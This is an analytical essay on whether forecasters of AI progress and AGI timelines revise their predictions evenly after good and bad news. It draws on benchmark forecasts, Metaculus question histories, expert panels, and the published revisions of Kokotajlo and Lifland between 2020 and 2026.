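Superforecasters were slow to update on one breakthrough from around the start of the tournament. The model Minerva had raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%, but in the first round they gave only a 5% chance that the score would be above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt acknowledges that some of them may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but not by enough. In August 2023, Metaculus put a 25% chance on the 2024 score exceeding the superforecasters' final 95th percentile.

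### Measures other than benchmarks

All of these underestimates concern tests. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers a wider range of questions, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. For each of these, Prieto calculated the percentile of the Metaculus forecast at which the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of a departure from an even spread.

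Although their errors roughly balanced overall, Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, though this could have been chance. When they expected too much, they tended to be wrong by a wide margin, with the true value more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th.

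However, most of these disappointments should hardly have changed anyone's AGI date. As Prieto points out, some of the computing questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and do little AI work. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the field's growth.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The next test involved people who expected fast progress. The AI Digest, a publication about AI, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, as it described in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The 421 respondents came mainly from its newsletter and its followers on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

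| Measure | When the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; the human baseline is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
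| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, the higher one belongs to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

The respondents were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. That overestimate may partly reflect faults in the test. Epoch AI doubted this, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. This made a score of 88% much harder to reach than it seemed.

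The largest miss was on revenue. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, as the companies' combined annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, and it grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also give 80% confidence intervals, and only 57.7% of those for revenue contained the true figure.

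The announcement of o3 also offers a rare chance to measure how far forecasters moved after a breakthrough. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a slight overreaction. The later forecasts were still much closer to the result, and some of the overshoot may be due to a difference in measurement, since the score of about 24% was OpenAI's own and Epoch AI's test of o3 gave 18.7%.

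Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. Some people have long timelines because they expect scores to rise slowly, but others expect scores to be high and doubt that high scores will lead to AGI. An unexpectedly high score should move the first group's AGI dates much more than the second's.

### The pace of AI 2027

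The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave specific figures for the rest of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

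The grade depends heavily on the averaging method. The project first averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75%, mainly because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The time-horizon prediction has two possible grades. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the scenario's forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error.

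In a later reply to a reader, the project conceded that the grade was arguably too harsh. When it wrote the scenario, it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. METR had not yet published its trial in which software developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. By the end of 2025, the project thought the speed-up had reached roughly the level it had assumed at the start of the year, so the grade reflected little of the real progress made in between.

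Progress that fell behind *AI 2027* was also less disappointing to some of its contributors than to others. Epoch AI notes that Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, has held a median AGI date of around 2031. So he would have expected progress to be somewhat slower than the scenario described.

### How fast progress can disappoint

In the year that AI progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted, it still progressed faster than its own long-term trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 estimates, put the recent doubling time of the time horizon at about three and a half months, down from seven months in METR's original estimate. The essay also found that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score, had been rising about twice as fast since early 2024 as it had before.

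The same result can exceed one forecast and fall short of another. Suppose the best system's time horizon is one hour at the start of the year. By the end of the year, it would reach 3.3 hours if it doubled every 210 days, the long-run rate that Greenblatt used in August 2025, or 6.5 hours if it doubled every 135 days, his estimate for 2025. He calculated that the horizon would need to double every 96 days for systems to do month-long tasks reliably by the start of 2028, and at that rate it would reach 14 hours. A result of 6.5 hours would be about twice the forecast based on the long-run rate and a little under half the forecast based on the 96-day rate.

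Even a forecaster who correctly predicts an ordinary year may have to push her timeline back afterward. Suppose she gives a 25% chance to a sudden jump. She would put the chance of full AI R&D automation by 2029 at 55% after a jump and 15% without one, so her forecast today is the weighted average, 25%. If no jump comes, which she thought most likely, she lowers her forecast to 15%, as Greenblatt did.

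These trends are less precise than they look. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, observed that the 2025 data would also fit a single jump when o3 came out, followed by progress at close to the historical rate. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw that pattern in the horizon at an 80% success rate, although the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that the errors are so wide that it doesn't matter whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last. It also reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more subjects, but it also consists of benchmarks, so it can't show whether AI is improving as quickly at messier work.

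### The forecasts for 2026

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

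In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which matched METR's original estimate of the trend, although newer METR estimates had been available since January.

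Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, underestimated progress in 2026 after erring in both directions the year before. In January, she reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She then predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. Any exact figure was poorly supported, since METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Greenblatt also wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several models in a row had been better than he expected.

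In January, Cotra had also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that she thought it probably wouldn't. Her August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI had solved every problem at that year's IMO but was still far from being able to organise a wedding. She cautioned that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

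Checking a forecast before its deadline also favours upward surprises. By August, a system could already have done something that Cotra thought unlikely in 2026, but a December deadline could not yet have been missed. The same applies to the panel's forecasts. Still, AI progress in 2026 was behind what some forecasters of fast progress had expected. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had predicted AGI by 2027, had sketched AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year. Halfway through 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged revenue to be well behind that.

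### Too little revision or lopsided revision?

A forecaster who keeps underestimating AI has probably revised too little after earlier surprises. Suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year and she expects it to double twice. If she closes half of the gap after each year, she will expect 2.5 doublings the next year and 2.75 the year after, and she will underestimate progress every time. She might be just as slow to accept bad news, or she might accept it at once. Her forecasts in those years would be the same either way, because there was no bad news to accept.

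Forecasters could also have repeatedly underestimated progress because it accelerated. A forecaster who had fully updated on the old trend would still have underestimated the faster progress that began in 2024. But acceleration can't explain why Hypermind's forecasters predicted lower MMLU scores than existing methods could probably already achieve, or why experts in 2026 predicted growth at METR's original rate. In both cases, the forecasters seem to have given too little weight to available evidence.

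On benchmarks, superforecasters and most experts show little sign of overreacting to breakthroughs. If they did, their forecasts would soon have become too high. They had too few disappointments to tell whether they respond to those any better. Steinhardt's contest could have provided a comparison, since progress on the image test was slower than the contestants expected, but his second assessment covered only MATH and MMLU.

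Forecasters who expected fast progress offer a better test because many of them overestimated AI progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026. Their revisions can show how the same people responded to surprises in both directions.

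## What do the histories of platforms and expert panels show?

Metaculus users have moved their AGI dates later by years at a time, so they don't respond only to good news. Their expected wait for AGI grew by about half between February and October 2025, then halved over the next twelve months. Their largest revision by far was towards earlier dates, in 2022 and 2023. Expert panels offer a weaker test because few of their organisers have asked the same people the same question twice.

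### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier one in January 2020. An early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which the system has to convince judges that it is human;
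- Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, with a score of at least 90%;
- the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, at the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages;
- the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which it must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Its Turing test lasts two hours and lets participants send images and audio as well as text, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the criteria. The system must also have expert knowledge of many fields and be able to assemble objects by following instructions.

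The tables below show how the median date on each question changed. The change in time remaining is the change in date minus the time that passed between the two readings.

**The weak question**

| Reading | Median date | Change in date | Change in time remaining | Releases since the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2055 | | | |
| Later in 2020 | about 2033 | 22 years earlier | 22 years shorter | GPT-3 |
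| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | about 10 years later | about 8 years longer | None that stands out |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 17 years earlier | 18 years shorter | PaLM, Gato, ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 16 months later | 11 months shorter | o1, o3 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 5½ months later | 2 months longer | GPT-5 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 10 months later | 6 weeks longer | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Mythos Preview |
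| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 12 months earlier | 15 months shorter | GPT-6 Astra |

**The general question**

| Reading | Median date | Change in date | Change in time remaining | Releases since the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | | | |
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | about 13 years earlier | about 15 years shorter | None that stands out |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | 26 years earlier | 27 years shorter | PaLM, Gato, ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
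| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 3 months earlier | 2 years shorter | o1, announcement of o3 |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 15 months earlier | 17 months shorter | DeepSeek R1, o3-mini |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 38 months later | 30 months longer | o3, GPT-5 |
| 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | 5 months later | 2 months longer | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | 15 months earlier | 17 months shorter | Claude Opus 4.6 |
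| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 2 months later | 2 months shorter | Mythos Preview |
| October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 23 months earlier | 26 months shorter | GPT-6 Astra |

The oldest figures are approximate. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives 2055 as the first forecast for the weak question, but The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives 2050. The 2020 figure for the general question comes from 80,000 Hours, which described the median as 50 years away. The most recent forecast for each question comes from Metaculus in late October 2026 but could be a few weeks older.

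### The swings of 2020 to 2023

The weak question's date moved much later between 2020 and 2022, although there had been no AI disappointments. Alexander thinks users overreacted to GPT-3. They took about 20 years off the date, then added about 15 back "for approximately no reason". Less than two years passed in the meantime, so the drift that affects any median date as time passes can explain only a small part of the 15-year increase.

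The date then moved sharply earlier around April 2022. Most of the users who commented attributed the change to Google's PaLM, a language model that worked much like GPT-3 but was trained with far more computing power. PaLM's results suggested that models would keep improving as companies spent more on training them. In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. One user admitted that the results had been predictable but said they still removed uncertainty. Removing uncertainty justifies some revision, but hardly one of many years. Another user, ranked among the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field" before the change, which would make the change a late correction of an old mistake.

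ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little effect on the date, according to Alexander. Someone who saw only The Decoder's two readings would probably have attributed the change to them, because both came out in the year between the readings and were much more famous than PaLM. Readings a year apart are too infrequent to link a revision to a particular release. Even the month Alexander gives for the turn is uncertain, because the forecasts were noisy and it may have begun around the end of 2021.

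The weak question's date reversed direction at least once between spring 2023 and July 2025. It was only 16 months later at the end of that period than at the start. In between, when the question had 1,516 forecasters, the date had reached 12 November 2027, and it then moved about six months earlier. At some point it had also been as early as 18 October 2025, the date quoted in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* when that market opened.

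### The swings of 2025 and 2026

How much later the general question's forecast date moved in 2025 depends on the starting point. Wiblin measured a move of a little over two years, from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033. But by 22 February the median was 4 April 2030, and from there it moved more than three and a half years later by the end of January 2026. If both early readings are right, users moved the date 15 months earlier in under two months, while enthusiasm for reasoning models was at its height, and later more than reversed that change.

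GPT-5 came out during this period, but the general question has no reading between February and October, so we can't isolate the release's effect on it. The weak question has two readings in that gap. Its forecast date was 2 May 2027 on 18 July, three weeks before the release, and 19 April 2027 in a copy from 31 August, which may show forecasts from before the release. By 30 October it had moved to 17 October 2027. The timing is consistent with a reaction to GPT-5, but also with other explanations. For example, Wiblin recalls that discussion in the industry that autumn was dominated by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's series of interviews about how unreliable AI was and how little it learned on the job.

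Users seem to have responded more slowly to the next breakthrough. Wiblin considers Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, the key one, and by December tens of thousands of programmers were praising it. But the general question's date moved later, from June 2033 at the end of October to November 2033 at the end of January. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of Metaculus pages, recorded an earlier date, April 2033, on 26 February, and by 20 March the date was August 2032. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that users accept good news at once and resist bad news.

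The recorded moves towards earlier dates were faster than the move towards a later one. The general question's date moved earlier by about nine months per month between January and March 2026, and by nearly eight months per month between July and October. Between February and October 2025, it moved later by less than five months per month. However, there are no readings between those two months, and if most of the change came in September and October, it was as fast as any move in 2026.

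The sizes of the updates are easier to compare. Metaculus gives the dates by which its users see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that AGI will have arrived. From February to October 2025, the time remaining until the 50% date, the median, grew by half, from 5.1 to 7.6 years. The time until the 75% date also grew by half, and the time until the 25% date grew by about four fifths. A year later all three had roughly halved, from 3 years to 1.4 for the 25% date, from 7.6 to 4 for the median, and from nearly 20 to 10 for the 75% date. This would be consistent with users concluding that AI was progressing about twice as fast as they had thought. A fall of one third is enough to cancel a rise of one half, so users more than reversed the lengthening of 2025.

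Using a fixed deadline, early April 2030, avoids the drift in the median. Drawing a straight line between the published dates gives a rough probability that general AI will arrive by then. It was 50% in February 2025, about 33% at the end of October 2025 and about 44% in October 2026. If arrival were equally likely at any time, the passage of time alone would have lowered the probability from 50% to about 45% in the first period and from 33% to about 27% in the second. Apart from this effect, the probability fell by about 12 points in 2025 and rose by about 17 points in 2026.

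The rise was somewhat larger than the fall, but Todd found that AI had beaten most forecasts by October 2026, so an even-handed forecaster in 2026 would probably have moved further towards early dates than they had moved towards late ones in 2025. The early record is harder to justify, since users moved their dates decades earlier in 2022 after results that some of them had expected. But that suggests they had been slow to accept good news, or had persuaded themselves to discount it after GPT-3.

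### Why the two questions parted in 2026

Alexander observed in 2023 that the two dates had more or less moved together, which suggested that both reflected AI progress in general. Between the end of October 2025 and July 2026, they moved in opposite directions. The date for the weak question, which sets the easier test, became ten months later, while the date for the general question became eight months earlier.

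The most likely reason is that the weak question depends on tests that nobody has much reason to run. An AI company gains little by showing that its latest model can explore Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984. The question also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet. And the system must be "unified", able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified" requirements, not because they doubted how fast AI was improving.

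Users who are waiting for somebody to run a test will push their forecast date back by about a month for every month in which nobody does. The weak question roughly followed this pattern between 30 October 2025 and 20 June 2026. In a little under eight months, its date moved a little over eight months later, to 23 June 2028. The models of that period were mostly better than people expected, though an observer could easily mistake the shift for a series of reactions to disappointing ones.

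The question can resolve through a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers, and if people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is when somebody first publicly described the qualifying system, which may be well before the vote. This may explain why users in October 2026 gave a 25% chance to a date before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may believe that a qualifying system exists but nobody has confirmed it yet. Others may not have updated an old forecast.

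### Who is in the average

The Decoder reported that the number of people answering the weak question rose from about 20 at first to 747 by spring 2023. This growth makes it impossible to tell how much of the large fall in 2022 and 2023 came from users who changed their minds and how much came from newcomers excited by the latest language models.

Newcomers explain much less of the 2025 swing. The weak question had 1,663 forecasters in July and about 1,700 at the end of October. Forty new forecasters who all chose late dates would have moved a simple median by a month or two at most, but it moved by five and a half months.

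But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones, so the community prediction is not a simple median. The weighting keeps neglected forecasts from dominating the result, but it gives extra influence to people who updated their forecasts recently. Alexander describes another version that gives more weight to users with better records. The same forecasts can therefore produce different dates and revisions, depending on which version someone quotes.

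Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later led the AI Futures Project, gave an example of this in a comment that Alexander quotes. He had not touched his forecast for almost two years before he returned to it in April and May 2022. He moved his date earlier mainly because he had built models and thought the question through, and little of what changed his mind came from new releases. But he thought that people often do such thinking around "splashy events", which lead them to revisit the subject and discuss it with one another.

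If more users return after an exciting release than during a dull few months, a weighting that favours recent forecasts will exaggerate the response to the release. The aggregate could then look biased towards good news even if every user who revised a forecast treated good and bad news evenly. Checking this would require each user's dated forecasts, because the published median doesn't show whether users changed their minds or a different set of users was active.

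### Panels that ask more than once

A panel avoids these problems if it puts the same question to the same people at set times. The forecasting group Samotsvety has come closest. In 2022, its members gave a 32% chance that AGI would arrive by late 2042. When the group met again in January 2023, eight members submitted forecasts, and Samotsvety (2023) describes the two sets of participants as very similar. The average forecast was 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which implies about 50% by late 2042. Six of the eight gave median dates between 2034 and 2039, and the other two gave 2050 and 2060. In 2023 they defined AGI as a system that can pass a demanding Turing test against a well-informed person with access to experts.

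Within months, largely the same people gave AGI almost the same chance of arriving by 2030 as they had previously given it of arriving by 2042. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but the group attributed only part of the change to new evidence, such as its members' experience with the latest systems and Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI. Members had also had more time to think, and some had begun to rely less on general statistical rules and more on imagining AI's progress year by year. A change of method can move a forecast a long way without any new evidence, so this revision can't show how strongly the group responds to good news.

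The AI Impacts surveys, led by Katja Grace, are much larger but mostly question new people each time. Of the 740 researchers who answered in 2022, only 45 had also answered in 2016. The 2023 survey covered thousands of recent authors, so most must have been new too. The median date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. 80,000 Hours takes the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 as a sign that ChatGPT surprised researchers as much as everyone else. That is plausible, although differences between the samples could explain some of the change. The wording of a question can also affect the median more than a year of news does. In 2016, the median date for automating all occupations was 2138, 77 years later than the one for all tasks.

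Both surveys asked about 32 narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and Alexander calculates that the typical predicted date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. This shift wasn't a response to disappointment. The 2022 respondents expected that AI would become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, a level the judges thought it had already reached in 2019. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it was. That habit moves predicted dates later as time passes, and would move them even faster if respondents ignored the news.

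The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel questions the same people repeatedly, but it first asked them for an AGI date in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Those dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

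In the institute's 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The superforecasters of 2026 gave roughly 40% by 2047. This difference may not show a move towards earlier dates, because the 2022 question used Metaculus's definition, which includes a robotics requirement, and the two groups were not the same people.

The panel has answered one related question twice, in mid-2025 and nine months later: how much will AI affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9? The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's estimates changed little, but 15% raised theirs by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Although AI mostly beat expectations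 over those nine months, about two in five of the people who changed their estimate by more than one point lowered it. Some panel members are therefore willing to revise downwards, but the comparison doesn't show what made them do so.

A panel has become more sceptical about AGI only if its members lower their probability for a fixed deadline by more than the passage of time requires. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time, Samotsvety's 31% for 2030 would have fallen to about 19% by January 2026 without any news, so only a lower figure would have shown greater scepticism. None of these panels recorded such a drop, but because of their timing, none could have detected one in 2025. Samotsvety's two rounds and AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 all came before the downturn, and the Forecasting Research Institute first asked for AGI dates after the recovery had begun.

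## What do individual forecasters' published revisions show?

In 2025, the individual forecasters with the fullest records moved their AGI dates later, some by years, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. None shows a clear reluctance to move later. These records are easier to interpret than those of Metaculus because new participants can't cause a change in one person's forecast. But the forecasters often gave no reason for a revision, changed the milestone they were predicting, or moved their dates because they had found a mistake in their own model rather than because they had learned something about AI.

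### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote *AI 2027* with several colleagues. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Lifland as a superforecaster who ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative. In January 2026, after several newspapers misreported how the two men's views had changed, they listed their past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI there as an AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. The last two rows of each table below come from the project's later updates.

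**Kokotajlo**

| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | None |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, though he joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
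| November 2025 | around 2030 | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | New METR estimates and impressive new models |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | New forecasting methods |

**Lifland**

| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | (first forecast) |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU |
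| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's change of view |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten; partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his own model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two finished versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's finding that AI tools slowed developers down |
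| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Adjustments to the new model's output |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | New METR estimates and impressive new models |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | New forecasting methods |

The oldest figures are rough. The project inferred Kokotajlo's medians of 2070 and 2050 from his Metaculus forecasts, in which he gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040 and later raised it to 40%. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which he could have expected before AGI, so the apparent 40-year move between 2018 and the end of 2020 may partly reflect a change in what he was forecasting. One of his 2023 figures was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The project also treats a forecast of "2035" as the middle of 2035, so Lifland's move to January 2035 may not have been a revision.

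Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, so his expected wait fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. If he had thought AGI equally likely to arrive in any year, the passage of time alone would have moved his median to 2029. By keeping it at 2027, he was treating those two years, which included GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, as mildly good news rather than ignoring them.

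Over the next twelve months, he moved his date three and a half years later, from mid-2027 to December 2030. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant, one of those years reflects only the passage of time. The other two and a half reflect a real change of mind, which doubled his expected wait to nearly five years. Lifland moved his date later by about the same number of years between April 2025 and January 2026, but his expected wait was longer to begin with and grew by less than half.

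### What prompted the revisions

Leaving out Lifland's doubtful half-year move, the two tables contain 19 revisions. Sorting them by the main reason each man gave produces this count:

| Main reason | Moved earlier | Moved later |
|---|---|---|
| Results achieved by AI systems | 4 | 1 |
| Forecasting models, arguments and other people's views | 5 | 4 |
| None stated | 4 | 1 |

Only three of the 19 explanations name a particular AI model, and all three were for moves towards earlier dates. Lifland thinks GPT-4 probably contributed to his move in January 2024, and both men cited new models in April 2026. Neither man named a disappointing release as his reason for moving later, even in 2025.

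They may have described good and bad news differently, so that doesn't necessarily mean only good results moved them. In February 2025 Kokotajlo said he had moved to 2028 because of Lifland and Jurkovic's argument, which estimates when AI will do well on difficult benchmarks and then how long it will take to get from there to automating real work. He said he probably found it convincing because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, and companies were gaining less from making it bigger.) So a disappointment did move him, although he needed an argument before he changed the number. He similarly credited his August 2025 revision to a conversation with Greenblatt, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and Greenblatt was revising his own forecast in response to that year's models.

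Some of the revisions weren't responses to AI progress. In July 2025, Lifland moved his date two years later, partly because he had corrected errors in his forecasting model. The size of such a correction doesn't show how strongly a forecaster responds to disappointing AI. The same applies to his revision that November, which followed the first results from the project's replacement model.

Lifland also has a record of resisting arguments for early dates. In 2021 he discounted the views of people who worked on AI because he suspected that the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. In April 2025 the two versions of his model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. He chose 2030 instead because he expected the model to contain mistakes and thought other methods pointed to later dates. In the project's August 2026 update,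 Lifland and colleagues report that he is glad he did. This caution could help explain why he moved his forecast earlier five times in a row between 2021 and 2025. If he had accepted the evidence for earlier dates more readily at the start, he would have needed fewer revisions later.

### The 2026 updates and the change of milestone

In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues led with their forecasts for the automated coder instead of AGI. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men also moved their AGI dates earlier by about a year and a half. Comparing their January dates for AGI with their April dates for the automated coder would overstate that shift as two and a half years for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland.

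In their clearest response to good results, Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimate of how long METR's time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They did so partly because new models had kept up the fast trend, but also because METR had changed its method and they had re-examined the older data. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. He attributed this to how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6.

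Lifland ran Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model with some of his own assumptions, which makes it possible to estimate how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project, Lifland reported that raising the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the automated coder's predicted arrival from June to October 2028. At that rate, Kokotajlo's cut from 5.5 months to 4 brought his date forward by about a year. Raising the required time horizon from one year to Lifland's figure of 125 years, about seven doublings, added another 14 months. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one was about 1.6 doublings, so it probably brought his date forward by only about three months. Most of his revision therefore came from the estimated pace of progress, and relatively little from his impression of one model.

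The next update, in August 2026, changed little. The AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because they use AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028, close to his previous prediction. The project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing them.

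A reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, had influenced the August forecast. The forecasters replied that it had not, because they had already assumed that more powerful models would arrive every few months.

The August update also changed what the dates mean. They are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments. Only some of the project's members had already been assuming this. News of a government slowdown can therefore no longer make the dates later, even if a law delayed AGI by five years.

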